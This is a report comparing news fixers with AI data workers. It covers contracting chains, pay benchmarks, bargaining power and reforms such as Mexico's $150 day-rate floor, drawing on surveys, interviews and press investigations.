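# What news fixers' pay, credit and safety can teach about the treatment of AI data workers

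## What fixers and data workers do

A news fixer is a local person whom a visiting journalist pays for access, translation and logistics, and often for reporting as well. Many fixers are journalists themselves, and some dislike the word "fixer". A data worker labels data, writes or rates the outputs of AI models, or screens content to help developers train and check AI systems. Both work for a client, the organisation that uses the finished work, which is a news organisation for fixers and an AI developer for data workers. Fixers and data workers often live in poorer countries than their clients do, and the public seldom learns their names. Complaints about fixers' pay, credit and safety are older than the current AI boom, and some news organisations have changed their terms in response. People who set terms for data work can learn from what happened if the two jobs are alike in the respects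 that matter.

### A fixer's assignment

A correspondent usually finds a fixer by asking colleagues who know the country. *“Fixing” the Journalist-Fixer Relationship*, a survey of fixers and journalists that Plaut and Klein published in 2019, found that 92% of respondents named word of mouth as the main way of hiring. Most fixers (73%) then negotiate their fee directly with the journalist or a producer. In the Global Investigative Journalism Network's guide *What Every Fixer Should Know Before Supporting an Investigative Reporting Assignment*, Emmanuel Dogbevi, a Ghanaian editor with years of experience as a fixer, says he settles the terms over Zoom.

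The fixer next finds people to interview. Khalid Waseem, a fixer in Pakistan, told Plaut and Klein how he did this for a journalist from the broadcaster Channel NewsAsia who wanted a story on human rights. Waseem gave the journalist several candidates to choose from, including the chairman of a human rights society and a woman who was an activist and constitutional lawyer. He wrote up each candidate's background and correctly guessed that the journalist would pick the lawyer.

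Meanwhile the fixer books hotels and drivers and secures access to officials. Once the team is in the country, the fixer usually translates too, which takes more than vocabulary. On assignment in Afghanistan, the reporter Mandy Clark kept getting indirect replies, chiefly from women. The man who was both fixing and translating for her suggested that his own presence might be the cause, as she told Plaut and Klein. Ukrainian fixers have to carry over military terms, idioms and regional dialects, and one inaccurate translation can change the meaning of a story, according to Yaroshenko (2026), in *What do fixers actually do?*

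The fixer also judges danger for the whole team. Laurie Few, an executive producer, told Plaut and Klein about a crew she had sent to Puerto Peñasco in Mexico to pursue a man she called only a "bad guy". Someone began to follow the crew, they ended up in a police station, and the fixer negotiated for them. Journalists do not always listen to the fixer's warnings. Dogbevi recalled a colleague who refused to continue with a project after foreign reporters ignored his warning to stay out of a dangerous forest.

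Fixers typically earn a day rate, a fixed fee for one day's work, and 75% of the fixers in the survey also had another profession. The correspondent flies home after the assignment, sometimes before the story comes out. "But the local fixer remains, facing the consequences," the Angolan journalist and fixer Israel Campos told GIJN. Tunde Omolehin, who has 17 years' experience in northern Nigeria, says in Nieman Reports' *I Was a Fixer. Here’s Why Journalism Needs to Rethink the Role* that he stays in the community and remains at risk long after publication.

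Journalists have always relied on local people, but much of the literature that Plaut and Klein review treats the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a turning point. Reporters there felt that they had become targets, and many British, Australian and American media companies closed Iraqi bureaus that were already shrinking. Freelancers and local journalists, who often worked as fixers, took on more of the work. Eason Jordan, a former CNN executive, recalled that Iraqi media workers became de facto reporters from the mid-2000s. Alex Thomson of the British news company ITN doubted that Iraq was so unusual, since journalists in Russia, Mexico or Algeria would have found that level of threat familiar. Both views come from the media scholar Colleen Murrell's work, which used interviews and did not count fixers before and after 2003, so the idea of a turning point is plausible but rests on informed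 impressions.

### A data worker's shift

Data workers mostly find work through outsourcing firms or microtask platforms. Outsourcing firms employ them, usually in an office, to fulfil clients' contracts. Microtask platforms are websites that offer small paid tasks to people they treat as self-employed. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, describes both arrangements and several hybrids across Africa and Asia.

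Office-based data work looks like other shift work. Corporate Staffing's *Associate- Data Annotation Job DDD Kenya*, a job advertisement from an outsourcing firm, lists duties that include labelling images, video, text and laser scans to the client's requirements, checking the results and recording ambiguous cases. Annotation means attaching such labels or judgements to data. An older report, the BBC's *Why Big Tech pays poor Kenyans to teach self-driving cars*, followed Brenda, a 26-year-old who took a bus each day from the Kibera slum to a building in east Nairobi for an eight-hour shift. She and more than 1,000 colleagues produced training data there, most often from images.

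The worker's task depends on the system the client is building. For a self-driving car, she draws a boundary around every object in a street scene. For a language model, she may classify the sentiment or intent of a text, or judge whether a model's answer is accurate and safe. In content moderation, she decides whether posts, images or text break rules, and developers also use these decisions to train automatic filters. Some of this material is grim or exhausting. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan annotator featured in 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, spent eight hours a day labelling what happened in every frame of pornographic footage.

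Quotas set the pace of data work. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025), one manager said he had to hold his team to 50 tasks a day. A moderator described nine-hour days with breaks of no more than five minutes. In accounts collected by GIZ, other workers had only seconds for each item and queues of hundreds or thousands of cases per shift. Cameras monitor them, and software measures their average handling time and flags inactivity. Employers often demand accuracy of 98% to 99%, and workers who fall short may have to work extra hours or may lose their jobs. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators*, Kenyan moderators said their scores also affected bonuses, schedules and contract renewals.

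Office workers commonly receive a monthly wage. In a study by Pidoux and colleagues, 34 of the 58 people who answered the salary question earned between $251 and $500 a month. The African Content Moderators Union reached the study's 81 respondents through its own network. Of these, 78 were content moderators, 67 were out of work when they answered, and nearly all who gave a location lived in Kenya. The study is therefore good evidence about Kenyan moderators, many of whom had worked for the outsourcing firm Sama, but much weaker evidence about people who label street scenes elsewhere.

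Platform workers have no office and often no fixed shift. *KI-proletarene i Kamerun* (2026), from the Norwegian edition of Le Monde diplomatique, describes a student, "Boris", who spends his evenings working in an internet café in Yaoundé, where a generator keeps the connection running during power cuts. He marks pedestrians, cars and road signs in scenes from the United States and Europe for Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. Remotasks pays him per accepted task, however long it takes, and he earns perhaps 500 CFA francs (about 0.76 euros) in four hours. AFP (2025) reported that Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín, works on five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task.

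Some recruitment fits neither model. Chinese AI companies have hired Kenyan students over WhatsApp, without contracts, to label video for up to 12 hours at a stretch, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*, which relays an investigation by the news site Rest of World. The students could earn as little as 700 shillings ($5.42) for such a shift.

### Why AI developers still buy human judgement

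AI developers still pay people in 2026 because most work can't be tested automatically. A computer can check whether code runs, and models have become good at programming by trial and error against such checks. No comparable check exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to describe in detail what good work consists of, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026).

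The article follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former freelance journalist who had moved into content marketing and then lost her work to AI. After an AI interviewed her, she joined Mercor, an American company that sells training data. The job required her to install monitoring software on her computer. For each task she wrote a question that a chatbot user might ask, then an ideal answer, then a long list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. One task took several hours. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client". The project stopped after two days, and a supervisor later announced that it was over.

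Katya's work is very different from Boris's, though both count as data work. Spending on work like hers is growing fast. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build large general-purpose models, according to figures from the technology publication The Information cited in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026). *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

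This demand may not last in its present form. Some researchers expect simulated software environments, in which a model learns by completing tasks, to replace human feedback in some settings. In July 2026 Mercor itself announced the purchase of a start-up that designs them. Synthetic data, which computers generate, is another substitute, but GIZ notes that people still have to validate and refine it. Mercor's revenue reflects spending on lawyers, doctors and writers, so it is a poor guide to the market for cheaper annotation. The report from Yaoundé is evidence that people were still labelling images for cents in November 2026, but not of how much of this work developers were buying.

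### What the evidence rests on

Much of the numerical data on fixers comes from Plaut and Klein's survey for the Global Reporting Centre, a non-profit that Klein founded. From mid-2016 they circulated an anonymous 20-question online survey through email, social media and journalists' forums. Respondents could identify as a fixer, a journalist or both. About 450 people completed it, from 70 countries according to the academic manuscript and 71 according to Plaut and Klein's summary for journalists, *“Fixing” the Journalist-Fixer Relationship* in Nieman Reports. In early 2017 the researchers interviewed 35 of the respondents. A first account of the results appeared that November in GIJC2017's *Fixing the Journalist-Fixer Relationship* (2017), on the website of an investigative journalism conference.

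The respondents selected themselves, and Plaut and Klein do not claim that the results generalise. Very few people answered from Latin America or East Asia. The manuscript reports no responses from fixers in the Arab world, although the magazine version quotes a fixer in Jordan. Most of the journalists worked for US or Canadian media. In every group of respondents, most had more than ten years' experience, so the survey probably missed many fixers who did a few bad jobs and left the trade.

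A more serious problem is that the manuscript and Nieman Reports contradict each other on how often journalists endanger fixers. In the manuscript, 56% of fixers believed that journalists had never placed them in danger, but in Nieman Reports, 56% said that journalists always or often did. The two texts also differ in smaller ways, such as on the share of people who work as both fixer and journalist. These errors make any single percentage less reliable than the broad pattern, which is that fixers and journalists describe the same relationship differently.

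Nobody appears to have repeated the survey. Later research on fixers is smaller and mostly qualitative. Rijnierse and Kotišová (2024), in *Beyond “Fixing”*, drew on ten interviews with local media workers in Beirut, which partly fills the Arab-world gap. Pendry (2025), in *‘Fixers’ as journalists*, interviewed locally hired news gatherers in Afghanistan, and the Ukrainian study that Yaroshenko describes had six interviewees. The closest thing to a new global survey is the one reported in the Reuters Institute's *New global survey shows many conflict reporters lack training*, which drew hundreds of responses from 54 countries but covered conflict reporters in general.

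No published work seems to compare fixers with data workers directly. The closest is *It Might be Technically Impressive, But It's Practically Useless to us* (2024), a study of how journalists and technologists work together on AI. It includes interviews with three data annotators in Chinese newsrooms, who were not fixers. None of the three had ever joined a formal meeting about the design of the tools that depended on their labels. This report therefore compares the two trades using separate research on each. The main figures on fixers are about ten years old, while those on data workers mostly date from 2024 or later, so differences in the numbers could partly reflect changes between 2016 and 2026.

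### When a reform counts as working

People have proposed many improvements for both trades, and proposals are easily mistaken for results. In this report, a working reform is a change that named clients have adopted, that outsiders can see in practice, and that has been followed by better pay, credit or safety for the workers.

Requiring adoption by a named client excludes good advice that nobody has followed. Plaut and Klein ended their study by suggesting a handbook of best practices for fixers, and in October 2025 AFP reported that Kenya's Data Labelers Association was about to publish a code of conduct for the major labelling platforms. Either document might do a lot of good, but only once a particular news organisation, AI developer or platform follows it. Visibility in practice requires more than a promise in a company policy. Someone other than the client must be able to check what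 the client does, for instance by reading a contract or a credit line, or by asking workers what they received.

The requirement that workers end up better off is the hardest to meet, and it applies to each benefit separately. A fixer who gets a byline at the old day rate has gained credit but no money. The requirement is also weaker than it may look, because a change can meet it without having caused the improvement. For example, a news organisation might sign a set of principles just before a war makes good fixers scarce and raises their rates. If nobody recorded what workers earned or suffered before a change, the change cannot meet the requirement, even if it helped them.

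## Finding out who sets the terms

A client can adopt fair terms that never reach the workers, because client and worker often have no contract with each other. One or more intermediaries stand between them, and each negotiates a new price and conditions with the next. Anyone judging whether the terms are fair has to know who hired whom, from the client down to the worker.

### How Afghan fixers pass work on

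A correspondent may deal with only one fixer and still depend on several other people. Pendry learned how this works in Afghanistan from 17 current or former fixers, ten in Kabul and seven abroad. Foreign journalists turn first to English-speaking fixers in Kabul, who often know few people in the province where the story is. Journalists in the province know the officials and the families but speak little or no English. So the Kabul fixer hires a provincial fixer, who may need helpers too.

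One interviewee, whom Pendry calls FM, paid his helpers himself and expected them to pay theirs. He said the trouble with this is that "the money goes narrower" at each step, though the job gets done. Another, TF, called himself a "fixer of a fixer". No foreigner ever employed him directly when he lived in Herat province. Other fixers asked him to find people in remote places, which he did by phoning relatives who knew someone who knew the person. He pictured the trade as a table of ranks, with foreign reporters at the top and fixers at the bottom. He had no place on it, but clung to it by his hands while his own helpers clung to his feet. The work still paid far more than his day job in construction.

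Pendry did not record the price at every step of any one chain, so his interviews can't show what share of a fee reached the person at the bottom. The individual payments he reports don't look low. FM gave a female colleague $100 for a half-hour interview in a place closed to men, and gave his cousin 150 euros for a single phone call. FM saw this as sharing out the foreigners' budget in a poor country. A third fixer, LQ, lets his clients choose between taking him to the province at his normal rate and paying the local journalist separately, or saving money by going alone while he coordinates from Kabul. He also tries to persuade them to pay local journalists who would otherwise help out of kindness.

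Removing the middleman doesn't always help the person below him. Some of LQ's clients cut him out once they knew someone in a province, and he says they came back with hundreds of complaints about overcharging and unfinished work. LQ has an obvious interest in saying this, but another interviewee described two journalists who hired a fixer in the Panjshir valley directly to save money, then found that he knew only a couple of English greetings. They returned to Kabul without paying him. A Kabul fixer would have cost more but could have warned them that the man barely spoke English.

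Twelve of the 17 interviewees came through the contacts of one Kabul fixer, so some of these habits may be specific to a single network, though the basic pattern is probably more widespread. When Pendry produced television news in Russia, his Moscow fixers routinely found a regional journalist to set up the story.

### From AI developer to labeller

A data worker's contracting chain usually starts with an AI developer that buys data from a vendor. The vendor may recruit workers through its own microtask platform or pay an outsourcing firm to recruit them. Trade names make the chain harder to follow, because a worker may know only the name on the login page. Scale AI runs Outlier and Remotasks, Surge AI runs DataAnnotation, and Mindrift belongs to Toloka, which is part of the Dutch group Nebius.

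Tubaro (2025) argues in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* that outsourcing lets developers profit from workers' output without managing them or setting their wages. Competition between suppliers then pushes pay down. Clients may still keep control, however. In Madagascar, local firms label data for French companies, which either run the production process themselves or leave it to more experienced contractors in North Africa. In some informal businesses in Madagascar, one worker accepts tasks and passes them on to family and friends, much as TF did in Herat.

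Pidoux and colleagues have made the broadest attempt to map such chains in Africa. Members of the African Content Moderators Union began with companies they knew from experience, because outsourcing firms change their names and often describe data work as "call centre services". Academics and union members then searched company websites for headquarters, offices and clients. They identified 17 firms, of which six have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America, four in Europe, and one each in the Middle East and South-East Asia.

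The researchers found that data work spans 43 of Africa's 55 countries, but only ten of the 17 firms currently have operations on the continent. Some of the others hire African workers remotely. The researchers identified clients for only seven of the firms. These clients include Google and Meta, which buy from the outsourcing firms Hugo and Sigma AI, and the car-parts maker Lear, which buys from Africashore. Most of the work goes to North America and Europe, but some clients are African. The South African company Realm Digital, for example, serves Standard Bank and the telecoms company Vodacom.

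The map is useful for showing which companies deal with each other but much less useful for measuring the industry. It lists more than three million employees for Africashore, which can't be right, and its figures of 410,000 for Teleperformance Nigeria and 82,000 for Majorel Kenya look like worldwide totals for the parent companies. It also reflects what union members in East and West Africa happened to know. Even so, a determined search by insiders found no clients for ten of the 17 firms.

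Informal chains, like those through which Chinese AI companies hire Kenyan students, are even harder to trace. Dosunmu and Waithira (2025), in *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China’s AI Models*, describe Ken, who works at 3 a.m. in Nairobi, deciding whether clips of waves and yoga poses are in slow motion. Workers like him apply through Google Forms and are paid by mobile phone. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, many don't know which company they work for because they deal only with middlemen, but they still have to meet the client's demands. Each worker has to classify up to 26,000 videos in a 12-hour shift, which leaves less than two seconds per video, and the middlemen post performance rankings daily. During the trial phase, the whole team can lose its work after one missed quota.

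### Following a term down the chain

A chain of contractors is easiest to trace from both ends at once. The worker can say whose name is on her contract, who sends her pay, whose instructions she follows and who can dismiss her. The client can say which vendor it pays, what it pays per hour and whether the vendor may pass the work on. If the two accounts don't connect, at least one intermediary is still unidentified.

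Workers' answers alone may not show who sets the terms. When Pidoux and colleagues asked which company appeared in people's contracts, 48 of 68 chose Sama, but 15 chose Facebook or its parent Meta, including four who named no outsourcing firm. Some of those 15 may have been naming the company whose posts they screened. In June 2023, a Kenyan judge also described Facebook as the "true employer" of moderators on Sama's payroll, according to CorpWatch's *Kenyan Court Orders Facebook Moderation Contractor to Pay Its Workers Back Wages*. Confidentiality is another obstacle. Of the 63 people who told Pidoux and colleagues about problems at work, 42 listed strict confidentiality agreements. A client that wants honest answers about its suppliers would have to release workers from those agreements first.

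An intermediary can also change a client's terms before they reach workers. Former Sama workers told CBS News in *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* that the company pushed them to finish faster than its clients required. If they completed a six-month contract in three months, they could lose the remaining three months' pay. Sama denies pushing them. If the workers are right, a client that checked only its own deadlines would have thought the workers' schedule reasonable.

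Promises by an outsourcing firm's managers need the same checking. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that scores companies on their treatment of workers, returned to Sama after the company made 24 commitments in 2023. Sama took part but did not give the researchers access to its sites or approve a company-wide survey, so they found 32 current and recent workers through unions, other contacts and a public call. They could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 commitments. Sama also gets about 1% of its workforce through a provider in India, which the assessment did not cover, so a client could not use Fairwork's score to judge those workers' terms.

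### What OpenAI paid and what workers received

Outsiders rarely see both what the client at the top of a contracting chain pays and what the workers at the bottom earn. One exception is OpenAI's use of Sama workers in Kenya from November 2021 to February 2022. The workers read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT. TIME reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers for *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, published in January 2023. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance.

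OpenAI's contracts set a price of $12.50 an hour, according to the passage of TIME's report quoted in Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*. CBS News later reviewed documents with the same figure. The worker's share follows from a simple division:

- at the lowest pay, $1.32 ÷ $12.50 = 10.6%
- at the highest pay, $2.00 ÷ $12.50 = 16%

The other 84% to 89% had to cover tax, managers, offices, equipment and counselling as well as any profit, and no published figures show how much went on each. It is also not entirely clear whether the reported wages were before or after tax. TIME's figures are take-home pay, but Naftali Wambalo, a former Sama worker, told CBS News that people earned $1.50 to $2 an hour before tax. Sama says it paid a fair wage for the region.

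A small share doesn't prove that a wage is unfair, since 15% of a high price can be worth more than 80% of a very low one. The share is more useful for judging what the client could have changed. The contracts were worth $200,000 in total, which would buy 16,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Adding a dollar to each hour would have cost $16,000, or 8% of the total, and would have raised take-home pay by at least half if all of it had reached the workers. To make sure it did, OpenAI would have had to write a wage floor into the contract and check the payslips.

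The case is weak evidence about margins in 2026. Sama ended its work for OpenAI eight months early because the work was so traumatic, and it left content moderation in March 2023. Anyone buying data work today would have to ask for the same two numbers.

### Who can afford to say no

A good fixer is hard to replace at short notice. Clients find fixers by word of mouth, so a fixer's name and reputation have value. A client may also depend on the fixer for its own safety, as the crew in the Mexican police station did, and so have a selfish reason to stay on good terms. Fixers can also turn work down. One of Pendry's interviewees found that money did not persuade provincial journalists whose own outlets wanted a story published immediately.

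This power depends on demand, however. Foreign journalists left Afghanistan for Ukraine in 2022, and the Kabul fixers whom Pendry interviewed were working less often and for less money than before the American withdrawal. Six of the seven who had moved abroad were largely or completely unemployed, presumably because their Afghan contacts were of little use there. People further down the chain, like TF, never had a reputation with foreign clients.

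Most labellers are in TF's position but lack the personal ties. They never meet the client, and a colleague with the same training can take over their queue the next morning. Faith, an image annotator at Sama, told Fairwork that when workers raise problems, managers remind them how many others would take the job. Between contracts, Sama's workers may wait unpaid "on the bench", hoping to be rehired, and some told Fairwork that fear of the bench kept them quiet. The number of people looking for work is less certain. CBS News put unemployment among young Kenyans as high as 67%, while the World Bank estimate that Fairwork cites is 11.9% for those aged 15 to 24. Figures that far apart must rest on different definitions of unemployment, and the higher one shouldn't be treated as settled.

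Platforms can deliberately build up a reserve of workers. For Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025), the journalists Kathryn Cleary and Marché Arends collected Mindrift's job advertisements every day from mid-March to mid-July 2025. They counted more than 5,770 postings for "AI tutors" and similar roles in 62 countries. The postings had only 238 different titles, and the reporters grouped those with identical requirements and descriptions to get 144 distinct roles, as they explain in GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype*.

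Many Mindrift workers waited weeks or months for a task. Since Mindrift pays per accurately completed task, an idle worker costs it almost nothing. "Tasneem", a South African, spent her days refreshing her screen. When the company announced a project called Elephant on the chat service Discord, workers had to post an elephant emoji to show interest, and the slow ones missed out. In July Mindrift celebrated the 10,000th member of its Discord server, which Tasneem took as bad news for her earnings.

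Cleary and Arends call this "labor hedging", which means hiring a large pool of people to show clients and investors that the company can expand quickly. They write in Pulitzer Center's *How We Investigated AI Hype To Serve and Empower African Audiences* (2025) that they first suspected Mindrift of using its unpaid entrance tests as free training data, but found no evidence of it. The evidence for labor hedging is better, though incomplete. Mindrift promises on its website that if a client asks for 50 cybersecurity experts, it will already have found and vetted them. The idea that the advertisements are also meant to impress investors comes from the sociologist Antonio Casilli and other academics, not from investors or internal documents. Mindrift told the reporters that it needs a large pool because its contributors typically work only a few hours a week, and that it repeats postings because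 people in many regions can apply.

Both explanations may be true, and either way, a platform with a vetted replacement for every worker has little reason to negotiate pay with any of them. Ephantus Kanyugi, who trained recruits for several other platforms, recalled more than 100 trainers in Kenya, each expected to take on 100 people a week. He thought perhaps ten in every 100 stayed. That is one man's recollection, but it suggests that some platforms would rather recruit again than improve the terms enough to keep people.

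### Specialists and office workers

Some data workers have bargaining power because few people know what they know. The civil rights attorneys whom recruiters court are the clearest example. But a qualification alone isn't enough. Joan Kinyua, who has worked for more than 20 microtask companies, told the Pulitzer Center reporters that an annotator with a PhD gets paid "like everybody else". Mindrift says it varies its rates by expertise, but also by location and the local cost of living, so two people with the same knowledge can receive different offers.

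Language specialists on Outlier have fared little better than ordinary annotators. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that one in Portugal estimated their pay at around $4 an hour once unpaid training and meetings were included, and a worker in the United States put theirs below $5. These are individual estimates, but they suggest that a specialist should ask how many other people could pass the same entrance test, since a fluent speaker of Portuguese has far more competitors than a civil rights lawyer.

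Another source of income also makes it easier to refuse. Many fixers have a second profession, and Tubaro describes how Argentine data workers often keep a main job and use platforms to earn extra dollars. Data workers in Madagascar seldom have that choice, and many of the younger ones live with their parents because the pay won't cover rent. But Tubaro points out that having a main job also lets platforms pay Argentines little and offer no protection, because a local employer provides the security.

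Office workers have the advantage of knowing one another. In April 2023 more than 80 moderators, who had also gone to court, staged a sit-in outside Sama's Nairobi headquarters over unpaid wages. Five weeks later the judge ordered the company to pay. The order can't be credited to the sit-in alone, but 80 strangers on a platform would have struggled to stage one. Kenyan platform workers have since formed an association of their own, so workers can organize without sharing an office.

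Working in an office does not make organising safe either. Sama now has a written policy protecting the right to join a union, but Fairwork found no independent workers' body that the company recognised. One worker said management had answered calls for higher pay or shorter hours with "You have a choice; you can quit." For an annotator on a six-month contract, that is closer to a threat than to the real option it could be for a Kabul fixer with other clients.

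## Setting the pay

People who badly need work will accept low rates, so having many applicants doesn't show that a job pays fairly. People usually judge fairness by comparing the rate with what others in the area earn, what it costs to live there, or what the client pays its own staff for similar work. A rate that looks generous by one of these measures can look insulting by another.

### Local earnings, living costs and the client's own payroll

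Sama judged its pay against local earnings, telling CBS News that it paid a fair wage for the region. Melissa Chan, who has worked for ABC News and Al Jazeera, told Plaut and Klein that a fixer's fee is fairly cheap for a news organisation but a lot of money in a developing country.

Local earnings may be too low to live on. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues report in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) that the average wage in Venezuela was $138 a month, which did not cover a household's basic food. A client that matched that wage could truthfully claim to pay the going rate while its workers' families went short of food.

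A living wage avoids this problem because it is calculated from prices. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) uses a version for self-employed people called the Living Tariff, which covers living expenses and the costs an employer would otherwise pay, such as insurance, internet access and electricity. But any living wage depends on an assumption about hours worked. An hourly rate that supports someone with full-time work won't support someone who finds only ten hours of tasks a week.

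Many workers prefer to compare their pay with that of the client's own staff. Vicente Calderón, who runs the news site Tijuana Press and has worked with foreign media for about 30 years, said in the Reuters Institute's *They are not fixers, they are journalists* (2022) that fixers deserve no less than media professionals get in the client's country. He also recalled clients asking him to cover stories in the United States from Tijuana, hoping he would be cheaper. Living costs in Mexico do little to justify paying less for reporting in California. Naftali Wambalo, the former Sama worker, made the same argument to CBS News about a job that would pay $30 in the US and $2 in Kenya.

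For labelling, a living wage is probably the best minimum, and comparison with the client's staff is most useful where two people do the same job. A dollar buys more in Nairobi than in San Francisco, and a client that had to pay American rates might stop hiring Kenyans. The second objection is stronger for data work than for fixing. A reporter covering Sinaloa needs a fixer who knows the place, but a client can send the same street scenes to labellers in any country with a decent internet connection.

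### What news organisations pay fixers

Plaut and Klein found in 2016 that fixers' rates ran from $50 to $400 a day, though some fixers earned less. In 2018 a postgraduate student in Nigeria got 15,000 naira a day, about $40 at the parallel exchange rate, for helping a journalist record memories of the Biafran war. He recalled in Nieman Reports that he tracked down elderly survivors, booked hotels and transport, and translated from Igbo. Francis Kokutse, a Ghanaian journalist who has worked as a fixer for more than three decades, told him that payment varies wildly and that some outlets follow United Nations per diem rates. Those rates are an odd benchmark for pay because they are meant to cover a traveller's meals and lodging.

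Current rates are hard to find, even for Ukraine. Ruiz Rosendo and Ponomarenko (2025), in *Interpreting and War Journalism*, interviewed six Ukrainian fixers and analysed 22 published articles and radio interviews. They report that fixers are sometimes paid in cash and without a contract, but they don't give a typical day rate. Fixers who register as sole proprietors can spend up to two full days on the paperwork for a few assignments, which lowers their hourly pay.

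Staff at Gwara Media, a newsroom in Kharkiv, Ukraine, earn an average of $600 a month, according to CJR's *How to Sell Yourself in Wartime* (2025). To raise money, the newsroom rents out its 2008 Hyundai for $100 a day, plus $50 for a driver. Four days' rental with a driver therefore brings in as much as an average employee earns in a month. A fixer who can translate and arrange interviews presumably charges more than the driver.

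Published accounts from Gaza describe how hard it is to pay people but seldom how much they get. Al Jazeera Journalism Review reports that journalists there who work per assignment lack adequate guarantees. AFP's global news director, Phil Chetwynd, said in the Reuters Institute's *Starved, displaced and exhausted* that the agency can still pay its freelancers through a complicated process. According to Nieman Reports' *Starved, Displaced, Killed*, a black-market broker takes 50% in fees to turn the money into cash. At that rate, a worker paid $150 would be left with $75, and a client who wanted her to have $150 in cash would need to send $300. University of Technology Sydney's *Local journalists and fixers are dying at unprecedented rates in Gaza* (2025) makes a legal and moral case for treating these workers as the client's responsibility, but a client who accepts it still has to decide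 who pays the broker's fee.

### The $150 floor in Mexico

The main reform fixers have proposed for pay is a published minimum. Frontline Freelance Mexico (2022), an association of freelance journalists, included one in its guide to hiring fixers. The association doesn't recommend a standard rate, because pay depends too much on the job, but it tells clients never to pay less than $150 a day. It says they should pay more if the fixer also drives or translates, if the assignment is dangerous, or if the fixer does a producer's work, such as developing the story or conducting interviews. It also recommends overtime after nine hours and pay for travel days.

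By local standards, $150 a day is a lot. Many Mexican journalists make less than $350 a month, and a fixer would earn more than that in three days. Andalusia Soloff, who co-founded the association, said in GIJN's *Fixer or Collaborator?* that two or three days of fixing could bring in a month's freelance income. Few fixers can count on an assignment every week, so the rate doesn't make them rich, but it does explain why a journalist might accept conditions that a visiting correspondent would refuse.

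The hourly figure is less impressive once it includes preparation. An effective hourly rate is total pay divided by all the hours worked, including the unpaid ones:

- nine hours for $150: $150 ÷ 9 = $16.67
- the same day plus nine unpaid hours of preparation: $150 ÷ 18 = $8.33
- the same two days, with preparation paid at 20% of the day rate: $180 ÷ 18 = $10

The 20% comes from a client's offer that Vudi Xhymshiti, a London-based journalist who now runs a production agency, described to the Reuters Institute. He told the client to find someone else. Preparation can also take much longer than a day. One journalist told Frontline Freelance Mexico that he had spent weeks looking for migrants who were in economic trouble because of climate change, planned to leave within days and would let a crew film them. Even five unpaid days before a three-day shoot would cut the rate to $6.25 an hour ($450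 ÷ 72). The association asks clients to pay for preparation whether or not they do the story, and that request may be worth more to fixers than the floor.

Neither the guide nor GIJN's article names a news organisation that adopted the $150 floor, or a fixer whose pay rose because of it. Some fixers were probably earning more already. On the hiring site Glimmer, a freelance journalist in Mexico City with reviews from October 2016 asked for $250 to $450 a day. The journalist had worked for Al Jazeera and The Guardian. One asking price is weak evidence of what clients paid elsewhere in Mexico, but it suggests that the floor was never aimed at people with that kind of experience.

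Journalists in small towns had the most to gain. Soloff told GIJN that foreign reporters often invite a local journalist for coffee and leave with all her contacts. Some of those journalists didn't realise that they had done professional work. A published figure is useful to them even if no client has endorsed it, because it shows them that they can charge and roughly how much. Nobody seems to have checked whether they now do, so the floor is still only a proposal.

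A pay floor is also hard to maintain when individual fixers can't refuse a lower offer. Fixers get work by word of mouth, so turning a client down may also lose them the next recommendation. Sofia Villamil, a Colombian fixer with 15 years' experience, told the International Documentary Association that she had never felt secure enough as a freelancer to say no. Xhymshiti's agency tries to solve this by negotiating for its producers. Some news organisations respond by approaching a producer directly and offering less, so he asks the producers to keep a united front. He has a commercial interest in their doing so, and his own account is the only evidence of how well it works. But unlike a published pay floor, an agency can at least withhold several good fixers at once.

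### What scarcity does to rates

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 created a sudden shortage of fixers. A local journalist who took up the work wrote in Gwara Media's *Working in Kharkiv as a Fixer* that experienced fixers were extremely hard to find and that dozens of requests for comments or contacts arrived almost every day in the first weeks. In Kyiv, Marta Rodionova and Kostyantyn Khudov, who ran a video production company, had more requests than they could handle, according to The Village Ukraine's *How The Washington Post and The Economist's fixers operate in wartime Ukraine*. Xhymshiti advised fixers to insist on proper pay at such times, since the chance might never come again.

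Rates therefore probably rose, but no one seems to have recorded what the same fixers charged before and after the invasion. New people also entered the trade. An interviewee in Free Press Unlimited's *Reporting in Ukraine* explained that some had lost their jobs in the war and others were attracted by the money. They included teachers of Spanish and French, whose languages foreign crews wanted. The newcomers would have limited any increase in rates. Ruiz Rosendo and Ponomarenko found that some fixers have since noticed a slight fall in demand.

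The effect of demand is clearer in Kabul, where Pendry's interviewees lost work and income once foreign journalists left for Ukraine, though no guideline had changed. So a shortage of fixers probably affects rates more than a published minimum does, but fixers can lose what they gained as soon as coverage shifts elsewhere. Rodionova and Khudov did better by turning a few frantic months into continuing work, she with The Economist and he with The Washington Post. Most data workers are unlikely to benefit from a comparable shortage, since a platform can recruit in dozens of countries at once.

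### Kenya: above the minimum wage, below the cost of living

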